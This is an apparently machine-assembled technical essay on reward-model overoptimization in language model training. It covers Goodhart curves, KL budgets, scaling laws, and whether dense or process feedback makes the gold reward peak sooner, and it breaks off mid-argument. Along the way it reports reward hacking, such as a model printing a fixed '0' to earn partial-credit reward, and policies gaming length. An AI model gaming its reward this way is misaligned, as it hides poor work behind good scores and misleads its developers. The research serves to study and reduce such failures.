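# Whether denser feedback speeds up overoptimization of imperfect reward signals

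## Overoptimization and the curve that measures it

Overoptimization occurs when further gains in a measured score come with losses in the quality that the score stands for. It can happen while training a model or selecting among its outputs, and it is a form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Developers of language models face it constantly because they can seldom specify exactly what they want, so they optimize a proxy such as a learned score, a checklist, or a second model's judgments. The score and the quality rise together at first, but later the quality falls while the score keeps rising. How soon this happens depends on the proxy and on how hard the developers optimize it. It may also depend on how often the feedback arrives, since scoring every step of a model's work creates more opportunities for scoring errors than giving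 a single score at the end.

### The vocabulary, on one example

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) started with a language model that could already summarize Reddit posts. Such a model is a policy, meaning that it assigns a probability to each possible next output. The researchers paid labellers to choose the better of two summaries of the same post, then trained a second model, the reward model, on those choices. The reward model takes a post and a summary and returns a score, r. Training adjusts the scores until 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) is close to the probability that a person prefers summary A to summary B. This formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the result.

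Reinforcement learning then changes the policy. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm, here proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes summaries that scored better than expected more probable. The difference between the actual and expected score is called the advantage, and it determines how strongly training reinforces an output. The return is the total reward of a response, summed over its steps. In this experiment the reward model scored only complete summaries, so the return was that one score, apart from a penalty described below. This is called an outcome reward, or sparse feedback. A process reward, or dense feedback, would give a separate score to each step, such as each sentence as the policy finishes it. A learned model that gives such scores is called a process reward model.

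Best-of-n is another way to use a reward model that takes less compute and leaves the policy unchanged. It draws n summaries of the same post, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score, so a larger n selects more strongly for that score.

Both methods shift the outputs away from those of the starting policy, and this shift is usually measured by the KL divergence. The KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the new policy gives each output and the probability the old one gave it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. If the new policy produces only outputs that together made up 1% of the old policy's samples, and keeps their relative frequencies, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a multiple of this log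 ratio, called a KL penalty, from the reward during training to keep the policy near the summaries on which the reward model was trained.

For best-of-n the divergence has a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from looking only at ranks. Let u be the fraction of the starting policy's outputs that score below a given one. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1; for the best of n draws, its density is n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average log of that density over best-of-n draws. Since the average of log u is −1/n, this equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Ten samples therefore give a divergence of 1.40 nats, and a thousand give 5.91. Many papers treat the formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs,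 so the true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to exact when every output is so improbable that n draws hardly ever repeat one, which is usually true of longer free-form text but not of one-word answers.

Stiennon and colleagues also trained policies with progressively weaker KL penalties, which allowed more optimization, and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. The summaries improved with light optimization but got worse with heavier optimization, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference. The reward model's score is the proxy reward, the imperfect score that training or selection maximizes. The labellers' verdict is the gold reward, which measures what the developers actually want and which they use for checking but not for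 training. Plotting gold reward against the amount of optimization gives the overoptimization curve, which rises, peaks and falls. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high proxy reward without doing the intended task.

### A gold model in place of people

Human judgments are too expensive to trace such a curve precisely. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced them with the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they treated as the ground truth. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, always marking the response it scored higher. The researchers held back a tenth of the labels for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy, usually of 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy by best-of-n or PPO, and scored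 the results with the gold model. They set the KL penalty to zero except in the runs that tested its effect.

The design makes gold scores cheap and free of labelling noise. But as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, it leaves out the gap between what a labelling process records and what people want. Their curves measure only how far a proxy departs from the source of its labels.

They wrote their results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. With R for the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, the fitted curves are

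- for best-of-n, R = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d)

The two coefficients differ between the methods and between proxies. Roughly, α sets how fast gold reward rises and β sets how strongly the curve bends downward. Gao and colleagues chose these forms by trying several and keeping the ones that fit the data, rather than deriving them from theory. They chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The form for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at the start, and they doubt that it holds near there.

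### Where the peak falls

Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so

d* = α/(2β), with a maximum gain of α²/(4β).

(A caption in the paper labels α/(2β) as the maximum score itself; it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so

d* = exp(α/β − 1), with a maximum gain of βd*.

Gao and colleagues show their coefficients only in plots, so the numbers here are illustrative. For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d* = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 147 samples to reach.

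| Samples n | KL (nats) | d | Gold gain R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve is flat near its peak. Going from 147 samples to 1,000 loses only a twentieth of the gain, which is well within the noise of many evaluations. The gain disappears only at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples.

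For reinforcement learning, take α = 1 and β = 0.4. Then d* = e^1.5 = 4.48, the divergence at the peak is 20.1 nats, and the maximum gain is 1.79. Past the peak, the gain falls more slowly than it does for best-of-n. At twice the peak distance, the best-of-n gain is back to zero whatever the coefficients, while the reinforcement learning gain is still 61 per cent of its maximum.

In both formulas the place of the peak depends only on the ratio α/β. A change that doubled both coefficients would double the height of the curve and leave the peak where it was. The two methods differ a good deal in how sensitive they are to that ratio. Raise β by a quarter in each example, leaving α alone, and the best-of-n peak moves from 4 nats to 2.6, while the reinforcement learning peak moves from 20.1 to 7.4. So a modest worsening of the proxy can bring the peak of a training run forward by a lot. (Comparing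 the two peaks with each other is another matter: reinforcement learning spends far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, which makes KL a poor yardstick across methods.)

### What moved the curve and what hardly did

The size of the proxy reward model had the clearest effect. As Gao and colleagues made it larger, β fell smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, they could hold α constant across all sizes, so a larger proxy changed only β, which made the peak later and higher.

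More preference data also helped, though the trend was less regular. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Above that, gold scores rose and overoptimization shrank as the data grew. Four passes over the same comparisons worked no better than one, but a single pass over four times as many comparisons worked much better.

Policy size made surprisingly little difference. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and had less to gain, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The larger policy did not seem to exploit the proxy's flaws faster, though two sizes are thin evidence. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence without measurably raising the gold reward, so its effect on the gold score was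 like that of stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

This list doesn't include the timing of the reward. Every proxy in the study gave one score to a prompt and a complete response, so density never varied. The fitted laws therefore have no term for density and cannot by themselves show whether denser feedback brings the peak forward. But we can use them to restate the question as whether a change in the feedback lowers α/β.

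### Why some errors flatten the curve and others bend it down

Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not necessarily make the gold reward fall. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus a constant, every score it gives is wrong, but it still ranks all outputs correctly, so best-of-n sampling with it can do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this example to argue that harm depends on how the proxy's error relates to the behaviours that optimization favours.

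Random error is the next case. Suppose that gold reward varies across responses with variance σ² and that the proxy adds independent, normally distributed noise with variance τ². Gao and colleagues prove that if gold reward is itself normal, responses whose proxy score lies c above average have a gold reward that lies, on average,

c · σ²/(σ² + τ²)

above average. With as much noise as signal, each point of proxy reward delivers half a point of gold. That is disappointing, and it is the reason why the winner of any noisy contest tends to be overrated, but the fraction is always positive. More selection always brings more gold reward, only less than the proxy indicates. This is regressional Goodhart, in the taxonomy that Gao and colleagues borrow, and since their own curves do turn down, they conclude that something else must be at work.

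The result depends on the error not being heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value doesn't shrink more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when the error is independent and heavy-tailed, the highest proxy scores go almost entirely to ordinary responses with extreme errors. As selection gets stronger, the average gold reward therefore falls back to its starting level, but not below it. If the error is independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, gold reward can grow indefinitely.

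Kwa and colleagues then looked at the scores of two open reward models and found them broadly consistent with light tails. If that holds for Gao's proxies too, independence must be the assumption that fails: the error must depend on the quality of the response, or on features that go with it. (They allow that OpenAI's reward models may simply have had heavier tails than the open ones.)

In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues give an example in which harder selection can lower average gold reward even though the proxy's error has mean zero at every level of quality and only its spread varies. Gold reward follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exactly right for responses more than one standard deviation from the average, and its error for the middling responses is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 2. Responses with a proxy score of at least 1 have an average gold reward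 of about 0.74. With a minimum score of 4, the average drops to about 0.32, because a large positive error on a middling response is far more common than a response truly four standard deviations above average, so nearly all the selected responses are middling. Kwa and colleagues put the limit under ever harder selection at 0. It should be 1, the top of the noisy range, because the best middling responses need the smallest errors to reach a high score. This correction doesn't affect the drop between minimum scores of 1 and 4.

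Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in their own experiments mostly to extremal Goodhart, a cruder kind of dependence. A reward model learns from a limited range of responses, and optimization pushes the policy outside that range. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. The summarizer showed an early form of this. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76.4 per cent of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6 per cent of the time. On this reading, ordinary noise shows up as a smaller α, and failures outside the training range show up in β. This interpretation of two fitted numbers doesn't establish causes, but it fits the finding that larger and presumably more robust proxies had a smaller β.

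Dependent error can also produce curves other than the hump. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, for best-of-n and related methods, the gold reward has at most one turning point under fairly general conditions. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then recover. A proxy can therefore be so bad that the gold reward has no peak for denser feedback to bring forward.

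### The same shape in other kinds of training

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found it in methods that train the policy directly on human comparisons, and Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted their win rates well (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

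Overoptimization also persists in a training method now common for tasks without checkable answers, in which a language model grades each response against a written list of criteria and the grades are combined into one reward for the whole response. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way on medical questions, with a cheap model as the training judge and a stronger one from another developer as the gold judge. Every 20 steps, both judges graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. A training judge that was too generous by a fixed amount would not explain this, because its score would have fallen along with the gold score.

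### How far a given amount of data will stretch

Gao and colleagues saw that more comparisons helped, without finding a clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K the KL budget that the policy may spend, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)).

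Aouad and colleagues model alignment as picking one candidate from a large pool, where the candidates' gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The smaller of two limits caps the gain in gold reward. First, a policy limited to moving K nats from a starting policy that doesn't depend on the rewards can gain at most σ√(2K), even if every reward is known. Second, M comparisons include at most 2M different candidates, and only some fraction p of those are suitable answers to the prompt. The data contain no information about the other candidates, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of about 2pM, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of 2pM. The researchers also construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the bound, and show that noisy labels don't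 change the form of the law.

The researchers repeated Gao's design at a larger scale. A gold reward model of 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers found each proxy's peak gold reward on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each, and plotted it against M, the number of labelled comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variance, compared with 80.3 per cent for a line in √M and 57.1 per cent for a line in M. More data therefore brings diminishing returns, with the peak rising about as slowly as a logarithm. The square root is less certain, because a plain log M explained 99.0 per cent for the same proxy and did very slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. The researchers also increased M by adding prompts, always with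 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. Some of the apparent effect of more comparisons may therefore come from their greater variety.

Their rule sets the budget at K ~ log(pM). A smaller budget leaves gains unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Since p is hard to know, the rule is more useful for deciding how much to change the budget than for choosing its absolute size. With ten times as many comparisons, the budget can grow by about 2.3 nats, which in best-of-n means about ten times as many samples. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40 per cent.

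The rule is a limited guide to training. Aouad and colleagues tested the law with best-of-n and with a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates KL-penalized reinforcement learning, but they left policy training to later work. The bound is also an upper limit on the gain, so it explains why the curve stops rising better than it explains why it falls. Finally, M counts comparisons between whole responses, and the law gives no way to convert labels on single steps into that unit.

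## Five changes that are all called denser feedback

Feedback density is the number of separate reward values a response receives. An outcome reward has a density of one however long the response is, and a process reward for a five-step solution has a density of five. Advantages don't count toward density. PPO usually trains a second network to predict the final reward from a partial response, and it credits each token according to how that prediction changes. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that every token can then have its own advantage even though only the last one earns a reward.

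Researchers use "dense" more loosely. The same guide defines reward density as the frequency of feedback, and varies it in a text-based game from one reward every 10.2 steps to one every 1.2. But it also calls a reward dense when a programming agent receives it only once, in proportion to the number of automatic tests its code passes. *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026) uses the word for partial credit on a whole response. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) applies it to a score for how few edits separate an output from its target, though it acknowledges that this doesn't reward individual tokens. At least five changes are called denser feedback, and they don't carry the same risk of overoptimization.

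### One wrong step, scored five ways

Take a simple problem. A school buys 6 boxes of 20 pencils, throws out 15 broken ones and divides the rest equally among 7 classes. Each class keeps 3 pencils and sells the others for 2 dollars each. How much does a class earn? A model answers in five steps:

1. 6 × 20 = 120
2. 120 − 15 = 105
3. 105 ÷ 7 = 15
4. 15 − 3 = 11
5. 11 × 2 = 22

The fourth step is wrong, and the answer should be 24. Suppose the outcome reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and a second response does the same calculation in three steps and gets 24. The numbers below are illustrative.

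| Feedback | Rewards for steps 1 to 5 | Density | Total | Total for the correct three-step solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | none, none, none, none, −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Same reward, spread over the steps | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.5, −0.2 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Step scores from a separate judge | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Partial credit at the end | none, none, none, none, −0.4 | 1 | −0.4 | 1 |
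| Selection at every step | 1, 1, 1, 0, then discarded | one per candidate step | none | none |
| Teacher's probabilities | 0, 0, 0, −3.9, 0 | one per token | −3.9 | 0 |

Spreading the reward changes when it arrives but keeps the total the same, so it is the only one of the five changes that cannot change how whole responses rank. Partial credit changes the size of the reward, which still arrives once, at the end. The other three change both the timing and the total.

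### Same total, different timing

Spreading a reward requires weights that sum to one. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the attention weights that the reward model assigns to tokens while computing its score, and gives each token the corresponding share of that score. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) includes a cruder version as a baseline, with random weights over the turns of a conversation. Neither method adds information about which responses are good. Since the weights are never negative, every share has the same sign as the total, so the three correct steps in the example lose reward along with the wrong one.

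Step rewards can point to the mistake and still preserve the ranking of solutions. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut each solution into six segments, had the model finish each partial solution up to four times, and used the share of right answers to estimate the chance of success. They credited each segment with the change in that estimate. Suppose the estimate for the pencil problem starts at 0.5, rises to 0.8 over three correct steps and drops to 0 at the fourth. The step rewards are then 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.8 and 0, which sum to −0.5. Every solution to this problem starts from the same 0.5, so each wrong one totals −0.5 and each right one 0.5. Step scores from a new source preserve the ranking as long as they sum to the old reward plus a constant.

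### Changes that reorder the responses

Scores from a separate judge usually have no such constraint. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that they can supplement the outcome reward or replace it. If they replace it, the wrong solution in the table outscores the correct one 4 to 3 because it has more valid steps. If they supplement it with weight w, the wrong solution totals 4w − 1 and the correct one 3w + 1, so the wrong one scores higher only when w is above 2.

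The result also depends on what a step score means. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes judges that predict whether a step is correct from judges that predict how likely it is to lead to the right answer. The fifth step is valid arithmetic, since 11 × 2 is 22, but no solution that has reached 11 leads to 24. A judge of the second type would score the step near 0, and the two solutions would score about the same.

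Whether a process reward model harms training can also depend on how its scores are used. In small pilots with three runs each, Singh and colleagues trained a model on the step scores of an existing process reward model. The trained model's accuracy ended at 4.3 per cent, against 40.8 per cent with the outcome reward alone, and adding the outcome reward to the step scores didn't prevent the collapse. When they used the same process reward model only as a baseline, a prediction that training subtracts from the outcome reward, accuracy was within about 0.2 points of the outcome-only result. Such a baseline changes how far an outcome differs from the prediction at each step, but not which outcomes training favours.

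With partial credit, the wrong solution might start from −1 and gain 0.2 for each of its three correct intermediate results. It would then score above a bare wrong guess but still below a correct solution. Even so, training can favour an approach that reliably falls short over one that sometimes succeeds, because it raises the average reward over many attempts. A program that always passes 84 per cent of its tests has a higher average reward than an approach that passes all of them half the time and none otherwise.

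*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a reward of 1 for passing every test with a reward equal to the share of tests passed. The second is denser only in the sense that it takes more distinct values. It is also a poor measure of how close a failed program is to a correct one. One brute-force program passed 84 per cent of its tests before running out of time. Another language model classified a model's failed attempts as near misses or fundamentally wrong approaches. In 116 of the 318 programming tasks with both kinds of failure, the best wrong approach passed more tests than the best near miss. *Agnostics* (2025) reports a plainer case of a model exploiting its reward. The model received 0.2 for any program that ran without an error but printed the wrong output, and it learned to submit programs that ignored the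 problem, for instance by printing a fixed "0".

Selection at every step compares candidate steps instead of totals. At the fourth step, the policy might propose both 15 − 3 = 11 and 15 − 3 = 12. A reliable judge keeps 12, and the solution goes on to 24. If the judge scores 11 higher, every later step builds on the mistake. Liu and colleagues contrast this kind of search with best-of-n, which chooses among finished answers. The two methods can select different responses even with the same judge, because a solution that starts awkwardly and ends well can win best-of-n but may be discarded at its first step in a search.

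A teacher model can score each token of a solution that a student model writes. The token's reward is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for it minus the logarithm of the student's. (This is the KL penalty with the teacher in place of the starting policy.) If the student gave "11" a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.01, the reward is log(0.01/0.5), or −3.9. After "11", both models give the wrong final answer, "22", a high probability, so it gets almost no penalty. *On-Policy Distillation*, a guide from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows this with a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The penalties fell on the phrases that led the student to its wrong answer, not on the answer itself.

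The sum of these rewards over a response measures how much more likely the teacher was than the student to write it. The sum doesn't depend on correctness, and *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) points out that the student gets the signal whether or not its final answer is right. A single word could therefore put a correct solution below a wrong one. If the student gave that word a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.001, the word would lower the total by 6.2. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, a teacher that favoured overlong, repetitive responses even though it hardly ever wrote them itself.

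### Accuracy, weight and the number of criteria

Even when an experiment does increase the number of rewards, it tends to change other things too, such as the accuracy of the judge, since scoring steps often requires a different model from scoring whole responses. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that an outcome reward model could be more accurate on test data than a token-level model and still train worse policies. With PPO, policies trained on the token-level scores averaged 5.85 points higher on mathematical problems. Higher test accuracy therefore can't be the general explanation for better policies, but density isn't the only explanation left, because the token-level model also learned to predict something different, the long-run value of each token.

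A change in the reward's total weight is easier to overlook. Five step scores of up to 1 each can total 5, compared with 1 for a single outcome reward. Unless the researchers rescale the step scores, the policy gets a stronger training signal as well as a denser one, and any KL penalty becomes relatively weaker.

Singh and colleagues show how much the weight on step rewards can matter. They trained with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each solution's reward with those of other solutions to the same problem, and added their success-based step credits at several weights. They centred the credits within each solution, which moved reinforcement between parts of a solution without favouring the solution as a whole. At weights from 0.25 to 1, accuracy was within 3 points of training without the step credits. At a weight of 5, it was 12.4 points lower, and the policy had moved about 30 times as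 far from its starting point in KL divergence as in the low-weight runs. The feedback was equally dense at every weight, so someone who tried only the highest might well have blamed the step rewards themselves for a problem caused by their weight.

The number of criteria is also distinct from density. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) groups tokens, reasoning steps, whole responses and checklist items together under "granularity". But a twenty-item checklist has a density of one if the grades are combined into one reward, as they were in the medical training runs of Yang and colleagues, while a judge that grades only toxicity can score every sentence. More criteria may make a proxy harder to exploit, or may give the policy more flaws to exploit, and either effect could be mistaken for an effect of density.

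### Fine-grained human feedback

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports one experiment that nearly isolates density and another that changes almost everything at once.

In the first, they trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue provocative prompts without producing toxic text. An automatic toxicity detector supplied the reward. In the sparse version, the reward was 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. In the dense version, the reward for each sentence was the drop in toxicity since the previous sentence. These rewards add up to the starting toxicity minus the final toxicity, which differs from the sparse reward only by a constant for each prompt. Both versions therefore used the same detector and criterion and ranked continuations of the same prompt in the same order, but the dense version also required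 the detector to score unfinished texts.

Toxicity fell faster with the dense reward and ended lower. The most toxic of four continuations scored 0.081 on average, compared with 0.130 for the sparse reward and 0.192 before training. The text was also more fluent, as measured by a larger language model. But the toxicity scores came from the same detector that supplied the reward, so this is faster progress on the proxy. Without a gold reward, we can't tell whether overoptimization came sooner or later. The increase in density was also small, probably from one reward per continuation to two or three, since continuations were capped at 48 tokens.

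In the second experiment, which is the hard case, the model wrote paragraph-length answers to questions using supplied passages. The sparse version had one reward model, trained on people's overall preferences between answers. The dense version had three, one scoring the relevance of each part of a sentence, one the factual accuracy of each sentence, and one the completeness of the whole answer. Human judges preferred the dense version's answers in 30.5 per cent of cases and the sparse version's in 24.5 per cent, with ties in the rest.

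Density, the number of criteria and the accuracy of the reward models all rose together. The completeness model picked the better of two answers 70.9 per cent of the time, whereas the overall preference model did so 57.2 per cent of the time on its own task, not far above chance. The results also depended heavily on the weights the researchers chose for the three rewards. Halving the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, with the same three reward models scoring the same units, made the average answer nearly 50 per cent longer. The share of sentences that the factual model passed rose from 76 to 86 per cent, while the share of sentence parts that the relevance model passed fell from 64 to 43 per cent.

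An experiment that changes density together with accuracy or weight cannot show which of them caused the result. Isolating the effect of density here would take one more training run, with the same three judges and weights but with all the scores added up and given as a single reward at the end. The difference between that run and the dense one would be the effect of density, while its difference from the sparse one would be the combined effect of the judges, criteria and weights.

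## What it means for overoptimization to come sooner

Even that extra training run would not settle what to plot the gold reward against. Its peak can come sooner in training updates, compute, KL divergence or proxy reward, and a change that makes it come sooner on one of these scales may have no effect on another, or even make it come later there.

### Four yardsticks

Training updates, the individual adjustments of the policy's weights, are the easiest to count because they are numbered in every training log. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) plots a clear case of overoptimization against updates, in which the process reward on validation data kept rising while the agent's success rate peaked and then fell. Such a plot is enough for a developer to choose which checkpoint of that run to keep, but it is a poor basis for comparing two runs because updates have no fixed size. Doubling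 the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment is, can make every update move the policy about twice as far.

Generated tokens and GPU time measure how much compute a run uses, but much of that compute may put no optimization pressure on the policy. In the dense-reward runs of Singh and colleagues, 91 per cent of the tokens went into trial completions that the researchers scored and then discarded. A token budget that allowed 584 updates with the outcome reward therefore allowed only 50 with the dense one. At those rates, a dense-reward run that peaked after half as many updates as an outcome-reward run would still need almost six times as many tokens to reach its peak.

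KL divergence measures how far the outputs have moved, regardless of learning rate or price. It works well for comparing runs that use the same training method. For example, Gao and colleagues compared policies of two sizes, and both peaked at almost the same KL, even though the larger one had moved less after the same number of updates.

But Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare different methods of optimization, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n. Best-of-n only selects among responses that the starting policy already writes, whereas reinforcement learning builds each new policy on the last one, and without a KL penalty its KL grows roughly with the square of the number of updates. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning at first needed more proxy reward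 to reach the same gold reward and later reached a higher peak in gold reward. KL also counts changes that affect neither reward. A summarizer that switched to British spelling would increase its KL from the starting policy without necessarily getting better or worse, whereas a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot while adding very few nats of KL.

Two runs of the same algorithm that differ only in when they receive reward are a borderline case, because step rewards may concentrate the changes on the tokens that matter and so yield more gold reward per nat.

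Training directly raises proxy reward, so proxy reward is a natural scale for comparing methods. But denser feedback often changes the proxy itself, and the sum of five step scores isn't in the same unit as one outcome score. A fair comparison would rescore the outputs of both runs with one fixed proxy and express the gain in standard deviations of that proxy's scores on the starting policy's outputs.

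### Faster along the same curve, or a different curve

"Sooner" can mean two things. On the same-curve hypothesis, denser feedback moves the policy faster along an unchanged overoptimization curve, so the gold reward at each KL divergence stays the same. On the changed-curve hypothesis, denser feedback alters the curve, so the peak is lower and occurs at a smaller KL. Gao and colleagues observed both kinds of change in their experiments. A KL penalty slowed the policy down without measurably changing its gold reward at a given KL, while a smaller proxy model raised β and changed the curve.

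The reinforcement learning formula, R = d(α − β log d), illustrates the difference. KL grows with the square of the number of updates, so its square root, d, grows in proportion to the number of updates. In the example run, d rises by 0.02 per update, with α = 1 and β = 0.4 as before. The table compares this run with one in which d rises twice as fast, one with a worse proxy (β = 0.5), and one with both changes.

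| Run | Updates at peak | KL at peak (nats) | Gold gain at peak | Gold gain after 224 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 224 | 20.1 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Twice the speed | 112 | 20.1 | 1.79 | 1.10 |
| Worse proxy | 136 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 1.12 |
| Both | 68 | 7.4 | 1.36 | −0.87 |

On a plot against updates, the fast run and the run with the worse proxy both peak early and have fallen to almost the same level after 224 updates. The height of the peak distinguishes them, but only if a gold measure on the same scale is available for every run.

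The distinction matters because stopping at the same KL avoids the loss entirely in the fast run, but not in the run with the worse proxy. A developer who stops the fast run at 20 nats gets the full gain of 1.79 in half the updates, so the extra speed does harm only if the developer keeps the old number of updates. With the worse proxy, stopping at 20 nats yields 1.12. Stopping at 7.4 nats yields 1.36, the highest gain on that curve, which is still 24 per cent below the original peak.

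Real cases can be hard to classify. In the runs where Singh and colleagues gave their step credits a weight of 5, accuracy fell from 25 to 12 per cent during training, even though the credits stayed closely aligned with an independent estimate of the direction that improves accuracy. Singh and colleagues call the collapse consistent with overoptimization. But the policy had moved about 30 times as far in KL as in the low-weight runs, so it could be well past the peak of the old curve or on a lower curve altogether. Telling which would require comparing accuracy at equal KL.

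### The geometry of stopping early

The connection between a worse proxy and an earlier peak is easiest to see in small environments, where researchers can compute the effect of every policy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses grid worlds and similar toy problems. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and the further a policy lies in that direction, the higher its expected return. The angle θ between the directions of the proxy and the gold reward measures how much the two disagree.

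Training first moves the policy straight in the proxy's direction, and the gold reward also rises as long as θ is below 90 degrees. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid, where the probability of some action has dropped to zero. From there it can only gain proxy reward by sliding along the face. Each additional face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, and at one of these turns the gold reward may start to fall.

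Suppose θ is 30 degrees. If a face turns the path 45 degrees away from the proxy's direction, the gold direction is at most 75 degrees from the path, so gold reward still rises. If the next face increases the turn to 70 degrees, the gold direction could be 100 degrees from the path, and gold reward could fall. A developer who knows θ but not the gold direction can detect this risk from the proxy, because the proxy gain per unit of distance has dropped from 1 to cos 70° (0.34), which is below sin 30° (0.5). Karwowski and colleagues prove that if this rate never rises during training, stopping when it first drops below sin θ (for a proxy vector of length 1) gives the best guaranteed gold reward of any stopping point on the path.

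In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop in gold reward, but it also gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the gold reward on average, depending on the environment. Without it, gold reward dropped in only 19.3 per cent of the cases tested. In the example, the gold direction could just as well lie on the other side of the proxy's, 40 degrees from the path, in which case more training would have kept helping.

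In this picture, the same-curve hypothesis means that training takes larger steps along the same path, and the changed-curve hypothesis means that step scores turn the proxy's direction away from the gold reward's. In the experiments, proxies at a wider angle to the gold reward tended to peak earlier (the correlation between angle and peak position was −0.34).

Karwowski and colleagues also varied how sparse the rewards were, but this did not test density directly because they set a share of the values to zero in both the gold reward and the proxy, which changed the task along with the feedback. Sparsity explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in the size of the drop, and the direction of that effect is unclear. The paper defines sparsity as the share of rewards set to zero, yet its default value for these tests is 1, which would make every reward zero.

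### The argument for an earlier peak

The main argument that denser feedback speeds up overoptimization has four steps:

1. Dense feedback carries more information per response than sparse feedback.
2. The policy therefore climbs the proxy in fewer updates.
3. The errors of the dense proxy are no smaller than those of the sparse one.
4. So the gold reward peaks sooner.

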